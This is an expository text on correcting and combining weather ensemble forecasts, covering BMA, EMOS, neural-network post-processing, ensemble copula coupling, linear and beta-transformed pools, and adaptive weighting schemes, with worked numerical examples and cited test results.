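Bayesian model averaging (BMA) also puts a distribution around each member, but it treats the identity of the best member as unknown. The forecast density is

p(y) = Σₖ wₖ g(y | fₖ).

Here fₖ is the forecast of member k, and wₖ is the probability that it will turn out to be the best. For temperature, g is a normal curve with mean aₖ + bₖfₖ and standard deviation σ. Raftery and colleagues fit these numbers to recent forecasts and outcomes:

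1. Find aₖ and bₖ by an ordinary regression of the outcomes on the forecasts of member k.
2. Guess the weights and σ. For each past case, calculate the probability that each member was the best, given how close it came.
3. Set each weight to the average of that member's probabilities, and σ² to the average squared error weighted by them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.
5. Adjust σ to give the lowest CRPS over the past cases.

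For example, if two members have equal weights, σ is 1 °C, and their errors in one past case are 0.5 and 2 °C, step 2 gives them probabilities of 87% and 13%.

The variance of the BMA forecast has two parts:

variance = Σₖ wₖ(mₖ − m̄)² + σ²,

where mₖ is the corrected forecast of member k and m̄ is the weighted mean of these forecasts. The first part is the spread between members, which changes from day to day. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if one knew the best member, and a raw ensemble leaves it out.

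Raftery and colleagues show a two-day temperature forecast for Packwood, Washington, from the University of Washington's five-member ensemble. The members used the same regional model but started from different centres' analyses. After correction, two members forecast about 12 °C and the other three 17 to 20 °C, so the distribution had two peaks, with 46% of the weight on the colder pair. The observed temperature was 19.5 °C, above all five raw forecasts but inside the 90% interval of the BMA forecast. The weighted members had a spread of 2.9 °C. If σ were 2.5 °C, for example, the standard deviation of the whole forecast would be 3.8 °C.

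The weights depend on both a member's past accuracy and how much its forecasts differ from those of the other members. The member with the third-smallest past error received a weight of 3% because its forecasts had a correlation of 0.98 with those of a slightly better member. The member that started from the Canadian analysis had larger errors but received 24% because it resembled the others less.

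Separate weights make no sense for members that differ only in random perturbations, such as the 50 in ECMWF's ensemble. *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members* (Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting) adapts BMA to such ensembles.

### Ensemble model output statistics

Ensemble model output statistics (EMOS) replaces the members with a single curve. For temperature it is a normal curve with

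mean = a₀ + a₁x̄ and variance = b₀ + b₁s²,

where x̄ is the ensemble mean and s is the spread. The numbers a₀ and a₁ correct the average error, b₀ adds uncertainty that the ensemble lacks on every day, and b₁ determines how strongly the forecast responds to the day's spread.

Suppose the ensemble mean is 12 °C, the spread is 1 °C, and the coefficients fitted to past forecasts are a₀ = −0.5, a₁ = 1, b₀ = 1 and b₁ = 1.5. The corrected mean is 11.5 °C, the variance is 1 + 1.5 × 1² = 2.5, and the standard deviation is 1.58 °C.

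| Forecast | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of less than 10 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 12.0 °C | 1.00 °C | 2% |
| Mean corrected | 11.5 °C | 1.00 °C | 7% |
| Spread corrected | 12.0 °C | 1.58 °C | 10% |
| Both corrected | 11.5 °C | 1.58 °C | 17% |

On a less certain day with the same mean but a spread of 2 °C, the variance would be 7 and the chance would be 29%.

Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues (2005), in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics and Minimum CRPS Estimation*, introduced the method. They choose the coefficients that give the lowest average CRPS over recent forecasts. For a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score for an outcome y is

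CRPS = σ{z[2Φ(z) − 1] + 2φ(z) − 1/√π}, with z = (y − μ)/σ,

where Φ and φ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal curve. In the example, an outcome of 10 °C gives a score of 0.90 for the corrected forecast and 1.45 for the raw one. An outcome of 12 °C gives 0.43 and 0.23. The correction loses a little when the raw mean is right and gains more when it is wrong, and the fit balances these over all the past cases.

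### The tests of 2005

Both teams tested their methods on the same two-day temperature forecasts from the University of Washington ensemble in spring 2000. The BMA team fitted its parameters to the latest 25 days, and the EMOS team used the latest 40 days with data. Both compared the range of the five raw members, which should contain two-thirds of outcomes, with two-thirds intervals from the corrected forecasts.

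| Forecast | Outcomes inside the interval | Average width | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | 28.7% | 2.6 °C | 2.07 |
| Members corrected for average error only | 31.1% | 2.4 °C | 1.89 |
| BMA | 66.9% | 5.3 °C | 1.62 |
| EMOS | 68.6% | 5.4 °C | 1.61 |

For sea-level pressure, correcting only the average errors made the overconfidence worse. The correction pulled the members closer together, so the share of outcomes inside their range fell from 53.9% to 40.7%. With EMOS, 65.9% of outcomes fell inside the forecast interval. That interval was narrower than the raw range in 28% of forecasts, so EMOS does more than widen every forecast by the same amount.

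These are large gains, but the test covered only one region and 39 days. For pressure, the fitted value of b₁ was mostly close to zero. When b₁ is zero, the width of the forecast does not depend on the day's spread, so EMOS becomes a fixed error bar around a better mean. When Gneiting and colleagues required the weights to be non-negative, which removed near-duplicate members, b₁ was mostly above zero, apparently because the near-duplicates had hidden a real link between spread and error.

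Raftery and colleagues also applied BMA to simulated ensembles. When the members had no relation to the outcome, the fitted bₖ were close to zero, and BMA gave much the same forecast as the long-term record, which is the best possible forecast in that case. When the ensemble was already fair, BMA's two-thirds interval contained 71.7% of outcomes, so BMA made a good ensemble slightly underconfident.

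The two methods tend to perform equally well, but EMOS has become more widely used because it is simpler. ECMWF tried several methods on its forecasts and got the best results from EMOS for each variable. Wind speed and rainfall need other curves, since neither can be negative and rainfall is often exactly zero.

### Quantiles, trees and neural networks

Some methods avoid choosing a curve. Quantile regression estimates the quantiles of the forecast distribution directly. For the quantile at level τ, it minimises a loss that depends on the forecast value q and the outcome y:

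loss = τ(y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) otherwise.

With τ = 0.9, the loss is 0.9 if q is 1 m/s too low and 0.1 if it is 1 m/s too high. The average loss is therefore lowest when 10% of outcomes exceed q. Quantiles fitted separately can cross, so that the 90th percentile falls below the 80th, and forecasters have to add constraints to prevent this.

A quantile regression forest uses many decision trees. Each tree sorts past cases into groups with similar forecasts, such as days forecast to be windy with little cloud. The outcomes in the groups that match today's forecast form the new distribution.

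These methods can also use forecasts of other variables. Suppose a model is 2 °C too warm on clear nights and correct on cloudy ones, and both are equally common. EMOS using only temperature subtracts about 1 °C every night, leaving an error of about 1 °C each time. A method that also uses the forecast cloud cover can remove the whole error.

Rasp and Lerch (2018), in *Neural networks for post-processing ensemble weather forecasts*, used a small neural network for this task. It took as inputs the mean and spread of 18 forecast variables, station details such as altitude, and a few learned numbers for each station, which allowed one network to adapt to all of them. It produced the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution and was trained to minimise the CRPS. On two-day temperature forecasts for about 500 German stations in 2016, the network significantly outperformed EMOS and quantile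 regression forests.

A wider comparison confirmed that the extra inputs help. In *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts*, Schulz and Lerch (2021) compared eight methods on a 20-member ensemble with a 2.8 km grid, using observations from 175 German stations. They fitted the methods to data from 2010 to 2015 and tested them on data from 2016. All eight gave calibrated forecasts, so they differed mainly in how much they narrowed the distribution on predictable days. Methods that also used variables other than gusts were significantly better, and neural networks were the best of these.

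*WeatherBench 2* (2023), which describes a set of standard tests for weather models, cites studies in which post-processing improved the CRPS of physical forecasts by up to 20%, depending on the variable.

### Correcting learned ensembles

Machine-learned ensembles may need less correction because their developers fit them to past weather, often by minimising the CRPS, much as EMOS does. *WeatherBench 2* suggests that learned models already do part of the post-processing implicitly, and that a fair comparison would pair them with corrected physical forecasts.

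But learned ensembles have also needed correction in tests at weather stations. Sop Nkuiate and colleagues fitted EMOS to British temperature forecasts from October 2024 and tested it on the next three months. EMOS improved forecasts from the learned AIFS-CRPS and a physical Met Office ensemble at all lead times and by similar amounts. A likely reason AIFS-CRPS needed correction is that it was trained on analyses, not station readings.

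Kocsis and Baran applied EMOS and quantile regression to ten-metre wind forecasts from ECMWF's physical and learned ensembles. Both methods improved both ensembles and removed much of the difference between them.

| Learned ensemble's CRPS compared with the physical one's | One day ahead | Ten days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 4.6% worse | 3.7% worse |
| After EMOS | 2.7% worse | 0.1% better |
| After quantile regression | 2.8% worse | Equal |

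After EMOS, the two ensembles differed significantly at a quarter of the stations one day ahead, down from 64%. A user who corrects the forecasts therefore has less reason to prefer one ensemble to the other. The corrected forecasts were still somewhat overconfident. The results cover only 79 days of one variable, and both ensembles have since changed.

In *Probabilistic Benchmarks and Post-Processing for Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Biegert, Koster and Lerch (2026) post-processed single runs of learned and physical models to make probability forecasts. For some variables, these forecasts beat ECMWF's ensemble up to a week ahead, though the results varied with the method and the model. The ensemble would be harder to beat if it were corrected in the same way.

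### Restoring the links between places and hours

EMOS replaces the ensemble members with a separate probability curve for each place and hour. As Gneiting and colleagues acknowledge, this loses the spatial patterns on which joint probabilities depend. It also loses the links between hours. Suppose the temperature forecast for each hour of a day has a typical error of 1.5 °C. The typical error of the daily mean is also 1.5 °C if the error is the same at every hour, but only 1.5/√24 ≈ 0.3 °C if the hourly errors are independent. The hourly curves are identical in both cases, so they aren't enough to determine the error of the daily mean.

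Forecasters restore the links between sites, hours and variables by drawing values from each corrected distribution and reordering them to match a template. In ensemble copula coupling, the template is the raw ensemble. The member that was warmest at a site receives the warmest corrected value there, the next warmest member receives the next warmest value, and so on. Forecasters repeat this reordering for every site, hour and variable.

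Suppose three members forecast the night's lowest temperature at two sites, a valley and a nearby hillside. EMOS gives corrected values of −2, 1 and 4 °C for the valley and −1, 1 and 3 °C for the hillside.

| Member | Raw valley | Raw hillside | Corrected valley | Corrected hillside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 (warmest) | 2.5 (warmest) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 (coldest) | 0.5 (coldest) | −2 | −1 |
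| 3 | 2.0 (middle) | 1.5 (middle) | 1 | 1 |

One member in three now has frost at both sites. If the forecaster had paired the values at random, the chance of frost at both would have averaged 1/3 × 1/3, or 11%.

The Schaake shuffle, named after the hydrologist John Schaake, instead uses observations from past dates, usually from the same time of year. It needs one date for each member. In this example, the three dates include a calm night on which cold air collected in the valley and left the hillside mild.

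| Past date | Observed valley | Observed hillside | Corrected valley | Corrected hillside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 (warmest) | 4 (middle) | 4 | 1 |
| B | −3 (coldest) | 5 (warmest) | −2 | 3 |
| C | 2 (middle) | −1 (coldest) | 1 | −1 |

Now no member has frost at both sites, but each site still has the same three values. Reordering therefore cannot change the scores at a single station, and the station results in *COBASE* (2025) confirm this for a range of such methods.

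The better template is the one with the more accurate relationships. The raw ensemble reflects the day's weather, such as a cold front that will cross both sites, but it also passes on the model's errors, and a coarse model may not contain the valley at all. Past observations include the valley's real effect, but a plain Schaake shuffle doesn't account for whether tonight will be calm or windy.

Another way to keep the links is to correct the members themselves. Schulz and Lerch include a method of this kind, which moves each member xᵢ to

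(a + bx̄) + γ(xᵢ − x̄).

The first part corrects the mean, and γ stretches or shrinks the members' distances from it. As long as γ is positive, the members keep their order at each site, so they don't need to be reordered.

### Short records and changing models

The accuracy of a correction depends on the past cases used to estimate it. Suppose the errors at one station have a standard deviation of 2 °C. Forty forecasts then give the average error only to within about 2/√40 = 0.3 °C, and less precisely if errors on neighbouring days are similar. Estimating how error depends on spread takes more data. Kocsis and Baran found that a 30-day record made their corrections unstable at lead times beyond ten days, so they used 60 days.

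Using more days does not always help, because a model's errors change with the seasons. In the 2005 test of EMOS, pressure forecasts improved as the record grew to 30 days, stayed about the same up to 45 and then slowly worsened. Schulz and Lerch avoided this problem with several years of data. To correct a May forecast, for example, they fitted EMOS to every April, May and June in the record, which worked better than using the latest days or the whole record.

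Forecasters can also pool data from several stations, but stations have different errors. *Spatially adaptive, Bayesian estimation for probabilistic temperature forecasts* (2015) found that, for an ECMWF temperature ensemble, a separate EMOS fit for each station was considerably better than one fit for all stations. Using information from neighbouring stations improved the forecasts further. Neural networks need the longest records, because each extra input adds weights to estimate, as *Improving the sharpness in neural network-based parametric post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2026) notes.

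A long record has its own weakness, because many of its forecasts come from older versions of the model. Suppose an upgrade reduces the spread in the EMOS example from 1.0 to 0.8 °C without changing the errors. The old coefficients now give a standard deviation of 1.40 °C instead of 1.58 °C, so the corrected forecast becomes overconfident. Kocsis and Baran call for new comparisons because ECMWF upgraded both of its ensembles in May 2026. But Schulz and Lerch cite evidence that long records often work better than short ones despite such changes.

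The most thorough solution is to run the new model for many past dates. These runs, called reforecasts, take a lot of computing, so weather services use fewer members for them. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024) reports that EUPPBench, the European weather services' shared test data for post-processing, contains 4,180 ECMWF reforecasts for 1997 to 2017. Each has 11 members, while the operational forecasts in EUPPBench have 51. If the members follow a bell curve, a spread estimated from 11 of them has a typical error of about 22%, compared with 10% for 51. A calibration fitted to reforecasts will therefore tend to give too little weight to the spread of the operational forecasts.

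### Rare extremes

Forecasts of extreme events are the hardest to correct, because the record contains few such events. A quantile regression forest can only reuse past outcomes, so it cannot forecast a value outside their range. Rasp and Lerch note that this is a particular disadvantage when the record is short.

EMOS can assign probabilities to values beyond those in the record, but these probabilities depend on the shape of the chosen curve. A normal curve puts 0.13% of its probability more than three standard deviations above the mean. A logistic curve, which has a similar shape in the middle, puts 0.43% there. Schulz and Lerch found that three kinds of curve differed only slightly in average performance for wind gusts, so average scores give little help in choosing the right tail.

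A single extreme value in the training data can also worsen the fit for ordinary days. When the data included exceptionally strong winds, Kocsis and Baran sometimes got absurd coefficients that ruined the forecasts, so they added a penalty on large values. Quantile regression predicted the 95th percentile of wind speed significantly better than EMOS after day seven.

Statistical correction cannot account for the causes of some extremes. Schulz and Lerch describe an earlier study of European winter storms in which EMOS improved gust forecasts overall but failed when particular small structures within the storms caused the gusts. If the model does not produce such a structure, EMOS cannot infer it from the model's wind forecast.

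### Correct the output or repair the model

This limit supports a broader objection, that post-processing hides faults that modellers should repair. In the rain example of the third section, the overconfident forecaster gave chances of 0% and 90% when the true frequencies were 10% and 60%. Relabelling these forecasts as 10% and 60% improves the Brier score from 0.192 to 0.15, but the resolution stays at 0.06 because the forecasts separate wetter days from drier ones no better than before. Extra input variables can raise the resolution, but only if the model forecasts them well.

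A correction can also make a bad model look adequate. If a model places storms too far north on some days and too far south on others, EMOS will widen the rain forecast at every station until it is reliable. The scores then look acceptable, even though fixing the model would have given much sharper forecasts. Users who need the whole weather map gain little from the correction, because the storms in the individual members are still in the wrong places.

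On the other hand, repairing a model can take years, and people need forecasts in the meantime. The fitted coefficients can also help modellers find the faults. A large b₀ suggests that the ensemble leaves out some uncertainty, and an a₁ of 0.5 shows that the members depart from normal twice as far as they should. Modellers can see these faults as long as they keep scoring the raw forecasts too.

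Part of the correction would be necessary even if the model's physics were perfect. The model gives an average temperature for each grid cell, and forecasters would still need local records to convert that average into the temperature at the bottom of a narrow valley.

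## Combining several ensembles into one distribution

A forecaster who receives ensembles from several centres can correct each one separately, but users want a single probability. The usual ways of combining forecasts can give very different probabilities, and the most popular one produces a combined forecast that is too cautious when the individual forecasts are well calibrated.

### Four ways to combine forecasts

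Suppose one ensemble has 20 members that follow a bell curve around 10 °C, and another has 60 members around 16 °C. Both have a spread of 1 °C.

The simplest method is to merge all 80 members into one set and count how many predict each outcome. The larger ensemble then gets three-quarters of the weight, only because its centre ran more members. A linear pool instead averages the two probability distributions using weights the forecaster chooses. Merging is the special case where the weights are proportional to ensemble size.

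Quantile averaging takes the average of the temperatures that the two forecasts give for the same probability p:

F⁻¹(p) = Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ⁻¹(p).

With equal weights, the medians of 10 and 16 °C average to 13 °C, and the 84th percentiles of 11 and 17 °C average to 14 °C.

The fourth method is the superensemble, which T. N. Krishnamurti and colleagues introduced in 1999. It uses a regression of past outcomes on the models' forecasts:

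forecast = Ō + Σᵢ aᵢ(fᵢ − f̄ᵢ).

Here fᵢ is the forecast or ensemble mean of model i, f̄ᵢ is that model's average over past cases, and Ō is the observed average. The regression coefficients aᵢ minimise the squared error. If all the averages are 12 °C and the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3, the forecast is 12 − 1 + 1.2 = 12.2 °C. This is a single value, so the forecaster has to add a distribution of errors, as in EMOS. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 1.8 °C for these errors.

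| Method | Mean | Standard deviation | Peaks | Chance of 12 to 14 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging members | 14.5 °C | 2.8 °C | Two, at 10 and 16 °C | 2% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 13.0 °C | 3.2 °C | Two, at 10 and 16 °C | 2% |
| Quantile average, equal weights | 13.0 °C | 1.0 °C | One, at 13 °C | 68% |
| Regression | 12.2 °C | 1.8 °C | One, at 12.2 °C | 39% |

Whether it is better to pool the forecasts or average their quantiles depends on why they disagree. If a cold front will either reach the town or miss it, the temperature will be near 10 or 16 °C, but the quantile average puts most of its probability between those values, where the temperature will almost never fall. If one model is usually too cold and the other too warm, the truth probably lies in between, and the pool is misleading. Pooling also keeps every member intact, so forecasters can still use the members to estimate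 joint probabilities.

The regression can use negative coefficients. Suppose the errors of a good model have a variance of 1, those of a poor model have a variance of 4, and the two have a correlation of 0.8. The best weights are then 1.33 and −0.33, so forecasts of 10 °C from the good model and 13 °C from the poor one give 9 °C. The poor model tends to exaggerate the good model's errors, so if it is the warmer of the two, the good model is probably too warm as well. The combination reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.8. A linear pool cannot use negative weights, because they could produce negative probabilities.

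### Why a pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide

*Combining probability forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proves that any weighted average of two or more distinct, calibrated probability forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) extends the result from probabilities of single events to whole distributions.

For example, let the departure of tomorrow's temperature from normal be

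Y = A + B + noise,

where the three parts are independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. One forecaster knows A and issues a bell curve with mean A and variance 2, because B and the noise are unknown. The other knows B and issues one with mean B and variance 2. Both forecasts are calibrated.

Their equal pool has a mean of (A + B)/2. Its variance is 2 plus the squared distance of each centre from that mean, (A − B)²/4. This squared distance averages 0.5, so the pool's variance averages 2.5. The error of the pool's mean is (A + B)/2 + noise, whose variance is only 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, so the pool is too wide.

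| Forecast | Mean | Average variance of the forecast | Variance of the error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | A or B | 2 | 2 | 0.80 |
| Linear pool | (A + B)/2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.71 |
| Quantile average | (A + B)/2 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.69 |
| Regression on both means | A + B | 1 | 1 | 0.56 |

The pool still scores better than either forecaster, despite its poor calibration. A bell curve with the pool's mean and the correct variance of 1.5 would score 0.69, so the excess width worsens the score by only about 2%. Averaging the two means instead of adding them worsens it much more. If A and B are both 2, both forecasters expect 2 °C above normal, but the best forecast is 4 °C above, because each forecaster knows of a different reason for warmth.

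In Gneiting and Ranjan's proof, Z is the probability that a forecast gave to values up to the outcome in a past case. If the forecast is calibrated, Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12. The pool's Z is the weighted average of the components' Z values. If each component is calibrated, this average has a variance below 1/12 unless the components' Z values are perfectly correlated. The pool's Z values therefore gather near 1/2, which produces the humped histogram of a forecast with too much spread.

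The same widening helps when the components are overconfident. If each forecaster in the example wrongly claims a variance of 1 instead of 2, the pool's average variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which equals the variance of its error. Gneiting and Ranjan think this helps explain why linear pools work well in practice. A forecaster who calibrates the components first loses this benefit and then has to narrow the pool.

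In theory, the best solution is to issue one forecast based on all the forecasters' information. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that this is often impossible, because forecasters usually share their distributions but not everything they know.

### Narrowing the pool

The spread-adjusted linear pool multiplies the width of every component by a factor c before averaging. In the example, the pool's average variance becomes 2c² + 0.5, which equals the required 1.5 when c is about 0.71. The method does not change the distance between the components' centres, so the pool stays too wide if that distance alone produces too much spread.

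The beta-transformed linear pool changes the pooled probabilities instead:

G(y) = B_α,β(Σᵢ wᵢFᵢ(y)).

B_α,β is the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto other probabilities. If α and β are both 1, the pooled distribution stays the same. If both are 2, B(x) = 3x² − 2x³, so a pooled probability of 10% becomes 2.8% and one of 90% becomes 97.2%. The range that held 80% of the pool's probability now holds 94%, so the distribution is narrower. Values of α and β below 1 widen it, and unequal values shift it to one side.

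Gneiting and Ranjan compared the methods on two-day-ahead forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport. They turned each of eight ensemble members into a bell curve, fitted the combinations to 500 days and tested them on 559 later days. The plain pool was clearly too wide, with a typical standard deviation of 2.15 °C, compared with 1.79 °C for the spread-adjusted pool and 1.77 °C for the beta-transformed pool. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the plain pool gave the actual temperature about 3% more probability density than the best single member, and the beta-transformed pool gave it another 5%.

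Bayesian model averaging did almost as well in this test. It fits the width of its curves and the weights together, so the curves narrow to allow for the distance between their centres.

In *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts* (2016), the researchers chose the weight, α and β that gave the lowest CRPS over recent cases. The beta-transformed pool is still less common than the linear pool, according to *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025).

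Forecasters can also apply ordinary post-processing twice, first to each ensemble and then to the pool. If one ensemble is always 2 °C too warm and the other 2 °C too cold, pooling them with equal weights gives the right mean, but the two biases add 4 °C² to the variance. The first correction removes this added variance, and the second removes the excess spread that pooling itself creates.

Sop Nkuiate and colleagues tested a way of combining ensembles on British temperature forecasts. They used EMOS to correct the Met Office's global ensemble and the learned AIFS-CRPS, averaged the results with equal weights, and used EMOS again to correct the blend. The first correction improved the blend, and the second improved it further, especially at short lead times.

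### Choosing the weights

Forecasters can give each model the same weight or base the weights on past errors. For example, they can make each weight proportional to one over the model's mean squared error. If two models have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.5 °C, the weights are 69% and 31%. These weights don't depend on how similar the models are, so two near copies together get twice the weight of one.

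Choosing the weights that minimise the CRPS takes similarity into account. As before, a and b are the average scores of the better and the worse model, C is the average difference between their distributions, and w is the worse model's weight. The blend scores

(1 − w)a + wb − w(1 − w)C.

This is lowest at

w* = ½ − (b − a)/(2C),

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. Using any other weight w adds C(w − w*)² to the score.

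With a = 1.0, b = 1.1 and C = 0.4, the best weight for the worse model is 37.5%, which gives the blend a score of 0.944. Equal weights give 0.950, which is less than 1% worse. Moderate mistakes in the weights therefore worsen the score only slightly.

Equal weights are hard to beat when the record is short because the forecaster has to estimate b − a from past cases, and chance errors in that estimate make the fitted weight wrong. Suppose the difference between the two models' daily scores has a standard deviation of 0.8, and C is known.

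| Independent past days | Typical error of the fitted weight | Average loss from that error | Loss with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 points | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| 64 | 13 points | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 365 | 5 points | 0.001 | 0.006 |

The fitted weight becomes better than equal weights only after 64 days. Neighbouring days are rarely independent, so a real record would have to be longer. With more models, there are also more weights to estimate. However, even a short record is enough to reveal a large difference in skill between models. With b = 1.4 instead of 1.1, the best weight for the worse model is zero, and equal weights give a score 10% worse than the best weights do.

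*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1993 finding by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to do at least as well as more elaborate combinations. Winkler and Poses studied doctors' estimates of whether patients would survive, so their finding is only indirect evidence about weather models. In tests on weather models, equal weights have done well where the models were similar in skill and badly where they were not.

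Weights can also depend on lead time, because different models are best at different lead times. An abrupt change in the weights creates a false jump in the forecast. If two models steadily forecast 10 and 14 °C, and the weights switch from 80/20 to 20/80 on day five, the blended mean rises from 10.8 to 13.2 °C although neither model's forecast has changed. The Met Office's software can avoid this by changing the weights gradually.

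### Weights that depend on place and weather

Chakraborty, Maulik and colleagues (2025), in *MoWE*, trained a neural network to set separate weights for every variable, grid point and lead time. The combined map is

Ŷ = Σᵢ Wᵢ ⊙ Eᵢ + b,

where Eᵢ is the forecast map of model i, Wᵢ is its map of weights, and ⊙ means that the program multiplies the two maps point by point. The weights at each point are positive and add up to 1, and the map b corrects errors that the models share. The network works out the weights and the correction from the forecasts themselves and the lead time.

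The researchers combined three learned models (Pangu-Weather, Aurora and one member of the ensemble model FCN3). They trained the network on forecasts for 1980 to 2014 and tested it on 2015. Its root-mean-square error two days ahead was up to 10% smaller than the best individual model's. It also beat the plain average of the three models for every variable and lead time tested. The plain average beat each individual model from about one or two days ahead, so part of the 10% comes from averaging rather than from the choice of weights. Reducing the network from 25 million to 9 million adjustable numbers changed the errors by less than 1%.

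Testing on 2015 is a weakness, because Pangu-Weather's training data ran up to 2017. Its errors, and the best weights to give it, may be different for weather outside that data.

TaiJi, the network by Wang and colleagues, also takes in the state of the atmosphere at the start of the forecast and in the 12 hours before. Two similar forecasts can differ in reliability depending on the weather they started from, and a network that receives only the forecasts may miss this difference. TaiJi's weights can be negative or greater than 1, as in a superensemble. Wang and colleagues trained it on forecasts from 2018 alone, which took about eight hours on two consumer graphics cards.

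The weights vary plausibly with lead time and latitude. The learned model GraphCast gets more than half the weight at the shortest lead times, and ECMWF's ensemble mean gets the most on day ten. For winds near the ground and at 850 hPa, learned models get more weight in the tropics and physical models get more at high latitudes.

Wang and colleagues also trained altered versions of the network to find out which parts of the design matter. The errors in the table are averages over lead times from 12 hours to ten days.

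| Version | Error in 500 hPa height | Error in west–east wind at 850 hPa |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TaiJi | 28.5 m | 2.88 m/s |
| Weights only between 0 and 1 | 29.9 m | 3.03 m/s |
| No added correction | 30.4 m | 3.09 m/s |
| Each model corrected first, then combined | 28.4 m | 2.83 m/s |

Unrestricted weights reduce the errors by about 5%, and the correction reduces them by 6–7%. Correcting each model before combining helps slightly more, as with EMOS. Wang and colleagues still combined the models first because that order makes the weights easier to interpret.

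The evidence that weights should depend on the weather is less direct. For global maps, Wang and colleagues compared TaiJi with its component models but not with their plain average or a fixed regression. For tropical cyclone tracks 36 hours ahead, TaiJi's error was 10% lower than that of the equally weighted average, and 17% lower in the third of cases where the models disagreed most. This pattern would be expected if the network gives more weight to the models that are more accurate in each case. But the track network also corrects the models' shared tendency to move cyclones too slowly, so the weights may not account for all of the improvement.

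TaiJi also takes its starting state from ERA5, which appears days later, so a working system would need ordinary analyses instead.

In their main tests, both networks produce a single map rather than a probability distribution. To get a distribution, forecasters would still have to add a distribution of errors to that map or apply a similar method to whole ensembles.

### Weights that change after every outcome

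A network with fixed parameters cannot adapt when a weather centre upgrades its model. Dhanuka, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *AdaWeather*, combine such a network with a method that updates the weights continually. In outline, the updating works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 random sets of weights for the ensembles. The weights in each set are positive and add up to 1.
2. For each new forecast, calculate the linear pool that each set gives.
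3. Combine the 1,000 pools, giving more influence to sets that have scored well so far.
4. When the outcome is known, add each pool's CRPS to the running total for its set.

If Sⱼ is the running total for set j, its influence qⱼ is proportional to exp(−ηSⱼ), where η = 2/(b − a) and the outcome always lies between a and b. If Fⱼ is the probability that set j gives to values up to some threshold, the final probability is

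F = ½ − ¼ ln[Σⱼ qⱼ exp(−2Fⱼ²) / Σⱼ qⱼ exp(−2(1 − Fⱼ)²)].

When all the sets agree, this formula returns their common probability. Otherwise it differs slightly from a weighted average, and the difference allows Dhanuka and colleagues to prove a limit on the method's regret. Regret is the method's total CRPS minus that of the best fixed set of weights, which nobody could have known in advance. For N ensembles and T forecasts,

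regret ≤ (b − a)(N − 1)/2 × ln T + constant.

Older methods of this kind have such limits relative to the best single ensemble. That is an easier target, because a good mixture can beat every ensemble in it. The new limit holds for any weather, but it is loose. With five ensembles, a temperature range of 40 °C and 730 daily forecasts, the first term is 527 °C, or 0.72 °C per forecast, which is more than the method's average CRPS in the test. After ten years, the term would be 0.18 °C per forecast. The proof also assumes an exact calculation over all possible weights instead of 1,000 random sets of weights.

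The test covered two-metre temperature over India in 2024 and 2025, at lead times of 12 to 72 hours, with ERA5 as the truth. It used three ensembles from learned models (FCN3, FGN and GenCast) and two from the physical models of ECMWF and Canada. Dhanuka and colleagues trained the fixed network on data from 2019 to 2022 and gave its forecast to the updating method as if it were a sixth ensemble.

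| Method | Average CRPS |
|---|---|
| Updated weights, with the fixed network as an extra ensemble | 0.503 °C |
| Updated weights alone | 0.515 °C |
| Older updating method, which aims for the best single ensemble | 0.537 °C |
| Fixed network alone | 0.541 °C |
| MoWE, retrained on the same ensembles | 0.557 °C |
| Best single ensemble (FCN3) | 0.583 °C |
| Equal weights | 0.699 °C |

The full method was 14% better than the best single ensemble. Its advantage was about 11% on the hottest tenth of occasions and 6% on the coldest tenth.

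Equal weights did badly here, but the test put them at a disadvantage. FGN, GenCast and ECMWF's ensemble each scored between about 1.0 and 1.2 °C, and their scores hardly changed between 12 and 72 hours. Forecast errors usually grow with lead time, so these ensembles probably had steady biases, perhaps because their grids represent mountains differently. Subtracting each ensemble's average error first would probably have made equal weights much more competitive. FGN was one of the two ensembles that contributed most to the mixture, despite its poor individual score.

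In operational use, a forecaster learns the outcome of a three-day forecast only three days later, so the weights always lag behind a sudden change in a model. The method also loses spatial patterns, because Dhanuka and colleagues score a blend by drawing its members separately at each grid point, so values at neighbouring points can come from different ensembles. Forecasters would have to restore the links between places, as they must after EMOS.
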